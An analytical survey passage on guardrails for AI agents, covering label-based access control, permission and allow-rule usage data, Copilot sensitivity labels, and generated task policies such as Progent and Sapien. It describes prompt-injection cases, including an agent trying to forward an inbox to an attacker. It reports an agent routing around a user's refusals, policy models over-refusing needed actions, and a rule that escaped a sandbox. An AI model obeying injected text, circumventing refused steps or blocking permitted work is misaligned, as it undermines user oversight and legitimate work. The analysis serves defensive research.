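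Memory makes this harder because a guardrail has to store labels along with the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. If the labels disappear when the first session ends, the forecast looks like an ordinary note in the second. This is the opposite of creep, because the data outlasts its restriction.

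The NeuroTaint paper presents a test of 400 scenarios with flows that label tracking tends to miss or misjudge, including flows across sessions and cases where untrusted text changes only the agent's choice of tool. On a scale where 1 means that a method finds every real flow and raises no false alarms, a method modeled on FIDES scored 0.522 and the paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928. The comparison favors NeuroTaint because the test was designed around the kinds of flow it looks for. NeuroTaint also examines records after the agent has finished, so it can find a leak but not block one.

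Their examples also show how coarse labels cause false alarms. A rule that flags any report written after the agent has read a web page will catch cases where a page tricks the agent into revealing a patient's diagnosis, but it will also flag every ordinary research report.

The benchmarks also leave out the people who would write a real organization's labels and policies. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore covered exactly the places where attacks would appear. They also wrote the policies themselves and adjusted the planner's instructions using tasks from the workspace suite. An administrator has no list of future attacks and would have to guess which sources to distrust. A cautious one would probably mark more of them as untrusted, and the agent would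 then complete fewer tasks than on the benchmark.

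## Usage data from deployed AI agents

Few agents in use today label what they read. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), most rely on a defensive instruction to the model or a hand-written list of allowed actions. Coding agents also ask their users for permission before risky steps.

Permission prompts and allow-lists are not label-based MAC, because the user can approve any prompt or widen the list, and the decision depends on the command the agent wants to run rather than on labels attached to the data it has read. Figures on prompts and allow-lists are therefore evidence about people switching enforcement off or broadening rules until they permit too much, but they are little use for studying label creep, since these agents have no labels to accumulate.

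### Approvals, allow-rules and bypass in Claude Code

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or use the network. Users can reduce these prompts by writing an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance, or remove nearly all of them by choosing bypass mode. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on manual mode, allow-rules and bypass mode, alongside its trial with 1,053 testers.

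| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| 39% rejected | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |

An attentive user would also approve most harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether rejecting 3% is too few. The 39% shows that users do refuse when they see a whole plan, but they may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they think it is unsafe.

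Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. If both figures measure the same thing, rejections fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that users disliked. Both figures leave out most of what happens in bypass mode, where people rarely see a prompt.

The allow-rules are better evidence of weakened control, because many of them permit almost anything. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program the agent gives it. Suppose a user gets tired of approving the same test script and allows all commands beginning with "python". The agent can then write a program that deletes a folder or uploads a file, and run it without asking. The audit2allow tool for SELinux similarly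 grants too much access when it fixes one refusal by allowing access to every file of that type.

A large share of active command-line users have a nearly unlimited rule, though it isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, 48% have a nearly unlimited rule, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about 24% of active users have a nearly unlimited one.

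Anthropic also reports that "that share," apparently the share of users with an allow-rule, was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, every active user would have a rule within a year, so the growth would have to slow. Part of the growth may occur because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it, so the share can keep rising even if people write new rules no faster than before.

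The 62% combines a drastic step with a mild one, and includes people who took either step only once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so frequent users count more. For example, if one user in ten starts 30 sessions a week in bypass mode and the other nine each start 10 with prompts on, bypass mode accounts for 25% of sessions but only 10% of users. Some bypass sessions may also be safe. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can do limited damage, but Anthropic hasn't reported how many bypass sessions run there. Bypass mode also keeps a few protections, including any rules the user has written to forbid an action.

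According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code users, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Inexperience therefore doesn't explain these choices. The study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Instead of checking each action in advance, some of them may now watch the work and step in when needed. This can be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

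Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The comparison is suggestive, but users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. Allow-rules also apply in manual mode, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt. If so, broad rules explain part of the harm that might seem to come from users approving prompts carelessly.

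Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in new versions, so the June figures describe how people behaved under an older default. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because those rules would have let the riskiest commands skip the review. It restores them when the user switches to another mode.

Auto mode's reviewer isn't a labelled-context guardrail either. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the files, web pages and other results the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in them can't influence the reviewer. A separate check scans those results for such instructions. Neither the reviewer nor this check attaches a label that later limits where the data may go.

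### OpenAI's account of friction

OpenAI saw similar behavior among users of Codex, its programming agent. By default, Codex may read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands within a sandbox, which limits what they can access. Anything else, even an ordinary network request, needs approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this requirement frustrates users and often makes long background sessions impossible.

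They report that some users react by switching to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others write rules that are too broad, and some approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command starting with "python". One settings file contained a rule that looked narrow but removed the whole sandbox, because it always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

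Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for how many people switched to Full Access or why, and they were introducing a product meant to reduce the friction. The internal cases are still informative because they come from staff at a company that builds these agents. Many of them presumably know what Python can do, so a lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain all the broad rules. This resembles the case of the SELinux administrators who understood the correct repair and still preferred permissive mode.

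An organization can take the choice away from its users. OpenAI published a settings file in which administrators require Codex to stay inside the sandbox, which rules out Full Access. That makes the restriction mandatory for the user, although it still doesn't involve labels. Experience with Android suggests the pressure would then move to whoever decides what the sandbox allows.

### What practitioners say they do

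Usage records show what people clicked but not how closely they looked first. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use programming agents. It asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

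Developers who reviewed the agent's code closely weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, though the sample can't rule out a larger one. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes did check several risky actions more closely, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to examine, while with a permission prompt they have to predict what a command will do.

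Among surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish which came first, so it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it gives reason to doubt that warnings alone would fix approval habits.

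The survey has clear limits. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded about two-thirds, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States. All behavior was self-reported, and the survey didn't ask whether respondents had allow-rules. Someone who approves every prompt quickly may have set up the tool so that only harmless actions trigger prompts, and someone with a very broad rule may have few prompts left to approve.

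Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described approving requests in a rush to deliver work.

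These answers support both habituation and a deliberate trade of safety for speed. Still, more than three-quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Self-reports probably make people look more careful than they are, and the respondents came through professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong views on the subject.

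People can approve actions in the moment that they did not want in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set standing rules, they chose "ask me" for most of them, which left the decision to whoever answered the prompt. These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model do the review, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up.

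One of the interviews shows a further weakness of approving commands one at a time. After the practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The new route may have been acceptable, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Refusing a command blocks one route to a result, whereas a label on a file applies to every route through which the file's contents might leave, provided the system checks them all.

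### How Copilot treats sensitivity labels

Microsoft 365 comes closer to label-based control. An organization's administrators define sensitivity labels, such as General and Confidential, and decide what each one does. Users or automatic rules attach the labels to files and emails. Some labels encrypt the file and limit what particular people may do with it. Users often choose the label themselves, so the system isn't fully mandatory, but they can't waive the restrictions that someone else's label puts on them.

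Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, answers questions and writes documents using material its user can already open. Copilot can use the text of an encrypted file only if the user also has the right to copy it, called EXTRACT. If Dana may view an encrypted merger plan but not copy from it, Copilot will link to the plan but won't summarize it. Administrators can also set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from summarizing anything with a given label, encrypted or not.

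When Copilot creates a document from labeled sources, the document inherits the highest-priority label among them. When labels have a single ranked order, this is a join. Like ADEPT-50's high-water mark, it can overclassify, since even a harmless sentence from a Confidential plan makes the new document Confidential.

The rule can also protect too little. Suppose an organization has separate labels for personnel and finance, each open only to that department, and ranks finance higher. A report that draws on both gets only the finance label, so finance staff can read personnel details they couldn't open in the original. In a military scheme, the report's label would include both categories, and only people cleared for both could read it.

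An inherited label replaces a lower one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher one. So if a writer labels a draft General and asks Copilot to add a paragraph based on a Confidential file, the whole draft becomes Confidential. If Copilot can't apply the label, for instance because the writer lacks permission to change it, Copilot leaves the paragraph out. These rules make label creep possible in ordinary office work. Microsoft's documentation explains them but doesn't report how many documents have moved to a higher label this way, how many needed the higher label, or how often it blocked someone's work.

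In other places, labels fail to follow the data. A label on a team's shared workspace doesn't pass to the items inside it, so Copilot can summarize messages from a Confidential team without showing any label. Copilot also doesn't recognize labels on Teams chats or on data from most outside sources. An agent that answers questions within a Teams channel checks whether the person asking may use a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel may see the answer. Microsoft warns the asker about this and lets administrators turn the agent off.

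Some administrators have responded to Copilot by tightening restrictions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024), a site for administrators, reports that some organizations removed the EXTRACT right from every permission level except Owner and Editor. This keeps Copilot from using labeled files on behalf of everyone else, but it also stops those people from copying text from the files. A more precise label setting, expanded in mid-2026, stops Microsoft's online services from analyzing the content of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with a chosen label.

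All of this depends on files having the right labels. Collab365's *Sensitivity label setting expands Copilot content blocking* identifies old unlabeled documents and inconsistent labeling as the practical obstacles. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* describes a tool that recommends default labels to organizations that haven't set any up, so evidently some run Copilot without labels. Neither source estimates how many files are labeled or how many labels are wrong. With default labels, more files would be labeled, but not necessarily correctly, because one default can't suit both public and confidential documents. According to its list of changes, Microsoft has also added an option that lets automatic rules override lower labels that people chose themselves, or remove labels altogether.

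### The Copilot fault of early 2026

For at least several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails that labels and a data loss prevention policy should have kept from it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers raised the problem on January 21. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot use confidential messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10, and a company spokesperson confirmed the fault to Fox News.

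The exposure was narrower than some headlines suggested. Copilot works with its user's permissions, and the messages were in that user's own folders. A support site for England's National Health Service (NHS) suggested that the service was affected, but the NHS told the BBC that the content had stayed with the people who wrote it and that no patient information had leaked, GMX reports. Still, organizations had set the policy to keep Copilot away from this material altogether, and it didn't work for those two folders.

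This was a software fault, not one of the four forms of decay. The labels were correct, and nobody had broadened a rule or switched off enforcement. The fault violated Anderson's requirement that the check run on every access. Counting settings would not have revealed it, because an audit in late January would have found the policy turned on. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros learned only from a reader's comment that the site's own organization was affected.

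### Guardrails that label an agent's context

A few products now label what an agent reads and enforce rules based on those labels. One is GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a tool for running agents on the software projects GitHub hosts. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes four main trust levels. The highest is for changes that maintainers have accepted into the project's main version, followed by material from the project's own members, then outside contributors, then strangers. Each workflow sets a minimum level, and software removes anything lower before the agent sees it.

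This is close to Biba's strict integrity rule. The agent never reads anything below its minimum, so its trust level never has to fall and it can't lose permissions halfway through a task. But it can miss information it needs. If the minimum is set at the members' level, an agent that sorts bug reports on a public project won't see reports from most of the public.

GitHub therefore provides what it calls "escape hatches". Maintainers can list trusted users, mark a single report as approved or, if they enable the option, endorse a comment with a thumbs-up. These are all endorsements in Biba's sense, and the last is so easy to give that a maintainer who likes a comment may raise its trust level without thinking about the agent. An organization can also keep a shared list of trusted users, which GitHub adds to each workflow's own list, so one careless entry can widen access in every workflow.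 Maintainers can also block users, and a block overrides every endorsement.

GitHub chose the defaults based on where it expected the restrictions to be worth the trouble. Public projects get the members' level automatically, while private projects get no filter unless someone sets one. The system also tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so it can't stop an agent from copying private material into a public project. GitHub says it intends to enforce secrecy later, much as Google ran SELinux in permissive mode on Android before enforcing it.

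Microsoft released FIDES, its research system for labeling an agent's context, as part of its Agent Framework for developers in May 2026. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also describes an experimental version in GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI. This version is off by default and covers only some tools. Production software therefore includes guardrails that use labeled context, but their availability doesn't show how many people use them.

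Microsoft's example shows how label creep could begin. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. After the agent reads both emails, it can't reply to Marco by itself, because only Alex is allowed to read both. That restriction is correct if the reply mentions sales. But if Marco only asked what time lunch was, the label would be just as restrictive, unless the agent had handled the two emails separately.

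A violation in Agent Framework either blocks the action or asks a person to review it, depending on how the developer configures it. A review prompt based on labels can name the data and the people who would newly see it, which is more useful than showing only a command. But if most replies from a mixed inbox trigger a prompt, Alex will face the same stream of requests as a Claude Code user. GitHub logs every item its filter removes, with the author and the reason, so it could measure how often the filter hides harmless material and how often maintainers then lower the minimum. Neither company has published such counts.

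## Tests of machine-written labels and policies

Many of the failures so far began with someone short of time or afraid of blame. Senator Moynihan wrote that for the lowest-ranking officials who classify documents, "the rule is stamp, stamp, stamp", as Lawfare recalls. A language model has no career to protect, and it can write a new policy for each task in a minute or two. This is the strongest reason to expect guardrails on AI agents to last longer than older forms of MAC. But models that assign labels usually learn from labels people chose, and people still decide how cautious the software should be.

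### Learning from diplomatic cables

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained software on about 981,000 State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 to predict each cable's original label from its text and from details such as the sender, recipient, subject and keywords. The software found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives, which seems to mean that fewer than 11% of the cables it flagged were not classified.

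Souza and colleagues counted cables marked Limited Official Use as "classified", though that marking had no clear definition. The software did better when they left those cables out. It couldn't learn from Top Secret cables, which were not in the collection, or from the 410,539 cables whose text was still withheld.

Some of the software's apparent errors were errors in the records. Among the unclassified cables that it rated most likely to be secret, hundreds had the wrong label in the database. One reported Japanese concerns about US inspections of nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had been Confidential. Others had probably been labeled too low, such as a cable about what an informant in Cyprus had said about the kidnapping of the president's son. The software also lacked context, such as whether a dull travel booking was for someone on a sensitive mission.

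Whether such software reproduces overclassification depends on how consistently people overclassify. Suppose officials write 100 harmless cables that the software can't tell apart. If they mark a random 20 of them Secret, the software will probably learn to mark all 100 Unclassified, which corrects the 20 mistakes. If they mark 80 Secret, it will learn to mark all 100 Secret. The software therefore removes occasional mistakes but reproduces habitual ones, which are the kind that fear of blame produces.

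Souza and colleagues proposed a system that would give each new cable its predicted label unless the writer overrode it, and would show which officials often departed from the norm. This would help with careless labeling, but it would also make an official who correctly chose a lower label than everyone else look mistaken. The researchers wanted the government to test how often officials agree on labels, because without such a test nobody knows how good the training labels are.

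Newer work still has this problem. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses cables published by WikiLeaks and calls their official labels "uniquely reliable" because trained officials chose them. A model would score well on that benchmark by agreeing with the officials, including where they overclassified.

The choice of score can also favor caution. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used a small language model to find sentences that governments may withhold from freedom-of-information requests because they reveal internal deliberations. It beat earlier software on recall, the share of such sentences it found, and on the F2 score. F2 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged sentences that really qualify, but gives recall more weight:

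F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A model with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.78, while one with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.55. This scoring makes sense if a person will check every flagged sentence. But if the flags become labels without a check, the higher-scoring model overclassifies.

### The State Department's declassification model

The US government must declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. In October 2022, the State Department began testing whether software could do part of this review. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the department's review division, described the project in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The department trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997. Because the reviewers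 had reread each cable decades later, the model did not simply copy the original labels, but it could still pick up the reviewers' habits.

The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. The department releases cables that score below a lower cut-off, keeps those above an upper cut-off secret, and has reviewers decide the rest. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.10 and 0.90 as example cut-offs. For the 121,536 cables from 1998, the department ran the model, had reviewers check some of its decisions, retrained it and checked again.

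| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 60% | 91% |
| Model would keep secret | 1% | 1% |
| Model unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with secrecy | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

*How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records*, an article on the trade site FedScoop, reports that the model matched reviewers 97% to 99% of the time on the 1997 cables. The department ultimately found nothing of its own to protect in 98% of the 1998 cables. If 1997 was similar, software that released everything would have been right about 98% of the time, roughly as often as the model.

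The number of secrets the model would have released is a more useful measure. In the second check, reviewers objected to about 10 of the 2,037 releases they sampled. At that rate, the model would have released about 550 cables that reviewers wanted to keep secret, compared with roughly 2,400 that the department kept secret. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 10 objections.

The model also withheld too much, partly by design. In the 1997 test, 99.29% of its decisions to release were correct, but only 81.43% of its decisions to withhold were. Reviewers check every decision to withhold, so they can still release a harmless cable that the model withheld, but correcting these mistakes takes time. Software that labels new documents would need a similar check, and few organizations have staff to spare for it.

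Stehle and colleagues blame the 58.1% agreement on reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and say that reminding them of the policy solved the problem. The model had helped expose their error, but if nobody had investigated, the department could have used the mistaken decisions as training data.

The US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume of human review by 80%. The department has people review a sample from each new year before it retrains the model, because what counts as sensitive changes. The results are good evidence that software can help lower the labels on old documents, which agencies have been slow to do. They are weaker evidence about new documents, which contain fresh secrets that readers need now.

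### Writing policy for operating systems

Automatic policy writing is older than language models. SELinux's audit2allow tool turns logged refusals into permissions, including any that were blocked attacks. EASEAndroid, a research system from 2015, tried to distinguish harmless accesses from attacks on Android. It started with the existing policy and a small set of accesses already known to be harmless or malicious. It then searched phones' logs for related accesses, added those it could classify to the set, and repeated the process. From 1.3 million logs, it generated 331 new rules for the policy's maintainers to consider. It also found eight categories of attack.

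Tests of language models that write SELinux or AppArmor policy are hard to find. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) uses machine learning to detect violations in SELinux policies, and suggests that language models could later explain them to administrators. Such explanations would help people who can't read the rules, but the paper doesn't test whether a model can write them.

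The closest large test is *Reparo* (2026), in which models wrote access policies for 228 software projects in Cedar and Rego, two languages for specifying who may do what in an application. The models then repaired policies that the languages' checking tools had rejected. After the repairs, only eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Cedar statements were still invalid, all in one project.

A valid policy can still be wrong. For example, a valid rule could let a web server read every file of SELinux's general-purpose type. *Reparo* therefore also compares each policy's decisions with separately generated test cases. Disagreement can reveal a mistake, but models also generate the test cases, so the comparison would miss a misunderstanding that affects both the policy and the tests. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) warns that inconsistency is also a risk, because small differences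 between generated settings could cause conflicts across a network.

### From a user's request to a blocked call

SELinux policy writers have to guess what a server's owner will want to do. With an agent, the user says what they want at the start of each task, and a model can write a policy for that task alone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

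1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for emails from Alice's address with that title.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that would let the agent read emails, look up Slack details and post messages. These rules add permissions, so they need approval.
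3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and this change takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails. One contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com, and the agent tries to obey it. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, which the policy allows.

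Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to determine which policy changes need approval. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one blocked. Even if the hidden instruction causes the language model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver will detect the added permission.

The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, much as a session's label could only rise on ADEPT-50. If the model had narrowed the Slack rule to the wrong name, the agent would need approval to correct it. But a task's policy can be discarded when the task ends, unlike a label on a saved file.

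### How often generated policies are wrong

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

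A policy that refuses everything stops every attack, so the number of tasks an agent completes matters as much as the number of attacks stopped. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested Conseca, an earlier Google system, on 20 office tasks. The agent completed 14 on average without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. Conseca sometimes refused harmless steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to do the task.

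Google's newer system, Sapien, writes policies that depend on what the agent has already done. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the invoices and may then pay only Acme, and only the amount listed. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system with four recent models. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On 20 longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

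This loss is much smaller than those caused by the label checks in ELBA and CaMeL, although the tests differed. One likely reason is that a Sapien agent doesn't lose any permissions just by reading an untrusted email, so label creep can't build up.

Under this approach, an attacker may still be able to misuse a permitted call. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent and that every model that read untrusted text had been fooled. They then looked for any permitted sequence of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo but only 65% on the full Toolathlon suite, where the attacks used tools that the task needed. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 32% of the Toolathlon attacks.

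More than four-fifths of the attacks that got through depended on what the content meant, which fixed rules can't check. Usually the agent put harmful content into something it was allowed to write. For instance, if a user asks for a summary of interview feedback, the policy can specify the file's name and location, but it can't easily detect whether the agent has changed a rejection into a recommendation. A labelled-context guardrail could mark the summary as untrusted, but it would mark an accurate summary the same way.

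Sapien also refused legitimate actions because the model wrote the policy without seeing the data. In one task, the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury", so the rule didn't match. In another, the user called a payment a standing order, but the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare but harder to work around, because they usually blocked the one action the task required. Of the 20 AgentDojo runs with a refusal, 11 failed.

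In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had two models predict which of 15 permissions each of 100 workplace tasks needed, and counted both kinds of error.

| Model | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with a few examples | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job | 23% | 21% |

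Before the test, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. At the loosest setting, Claude Haiku still denied a necessary permission on 10% of tasks, and its precision fell to about 0.70. The results show the usual trade-off between blocking work and granting too much, though the test set was small and its tasks came from an invented company.

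Models that write policies can also become very cautious when a task is unfamiliar. In *ActGov* (2026), policies learned from one set of tasks stopped every attack on a different set, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Tiffany and colleagues saw similar caution when a model had to allow or forbid each tool for a whole task. The model forbade sending email because the user hadn't mentioned it, and the task failed because the user's to-do list included sending a reply. This caution stops other people's work, as overclassification does, but officials who classify too much are protecting themselves, while these models follow instructions and examples that favor security.

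### Who can check the rules

Generated policies avoid one cause of complexity. A rule written for a single task doesn't have to stay on the machine for years, so nobody needs to work out later why it is there. Progent's policy for Alice's email has four rules, while Red Hat's SELinux policy had more than 260,000.

But short policies can still be hard to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example in which Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. A user who read only Conseca's explanation of the rule would miss two problems. According to the explanation, the recipient must be on the list of users from work, but the rule only checks for "@work.com" in the address, so it would accept someone at work.com who isn't on the list. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject, in lower case, so the agent couldn't send a reply titled "URGENT: server down".

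Sapien's rules include short Python programs, which most users can't check, and its designers hope that nobody will have to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that software should prove that each generated policy enforces the intended constraints, but acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant is unsolved. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that applying a rule consistently doesn't help if the rule is wrong. For now, some researchers check policies by hand. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes correcting a model's policies for ten tasks and using some of them as examples for the rest, but warns that the results could still be too strict or too loose.

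An attacker might also mislead the model that writes the policy. The best defense is to write the policy before any model reads untrusted data. Sapien's policy writer initially receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions injected into an email can't influence it. Conseca's also receives information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses. But the model then has to predict what the agent will find, which caused many of Sapien's mistaken refusals.

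Requests like "Do the tasks on my TODO list" can't be handled this way, because nobody can write a narrow policy before reading the list. Sapien first allows the agent only to fetch the list, then writes the remaining rules from it. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the list part of the request. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, but if an attacker can edit it too, Sapien will write rules that permit the attacker's tasks.

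Progent updates its policy from new data more freely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text could lead such updates to loosen the rules. The solver would detect the loosening, but someone still has to refuse the change. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates needed approval. If each task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once.

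Those approvals had only a small effect on the attack rate in the tests. The 1.0% attack rate on AgentDojo came from runs in which Progent approved every request automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attacks aimed at the update process raised the rate only slightly. A careful human reviewer reduced the rate to zero, but that reviewer knew to reject unrestricted payments and suspicious addresses. Claude Code's users, who approve nearly all permission prompts, may be closer to the careless user.

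Sapien returns each refusal to the agent instead of asking the user for approval, so a user whose task fails because of a bad rule is never prompted to correct it. Writing the policy also makes users wait. On AgentDojo's short tasks, it took 43 to 100 seconds on average, about two-thirds of the total running time. Users who can switch to a faster mode without a policy have a reason to do so for every small job.
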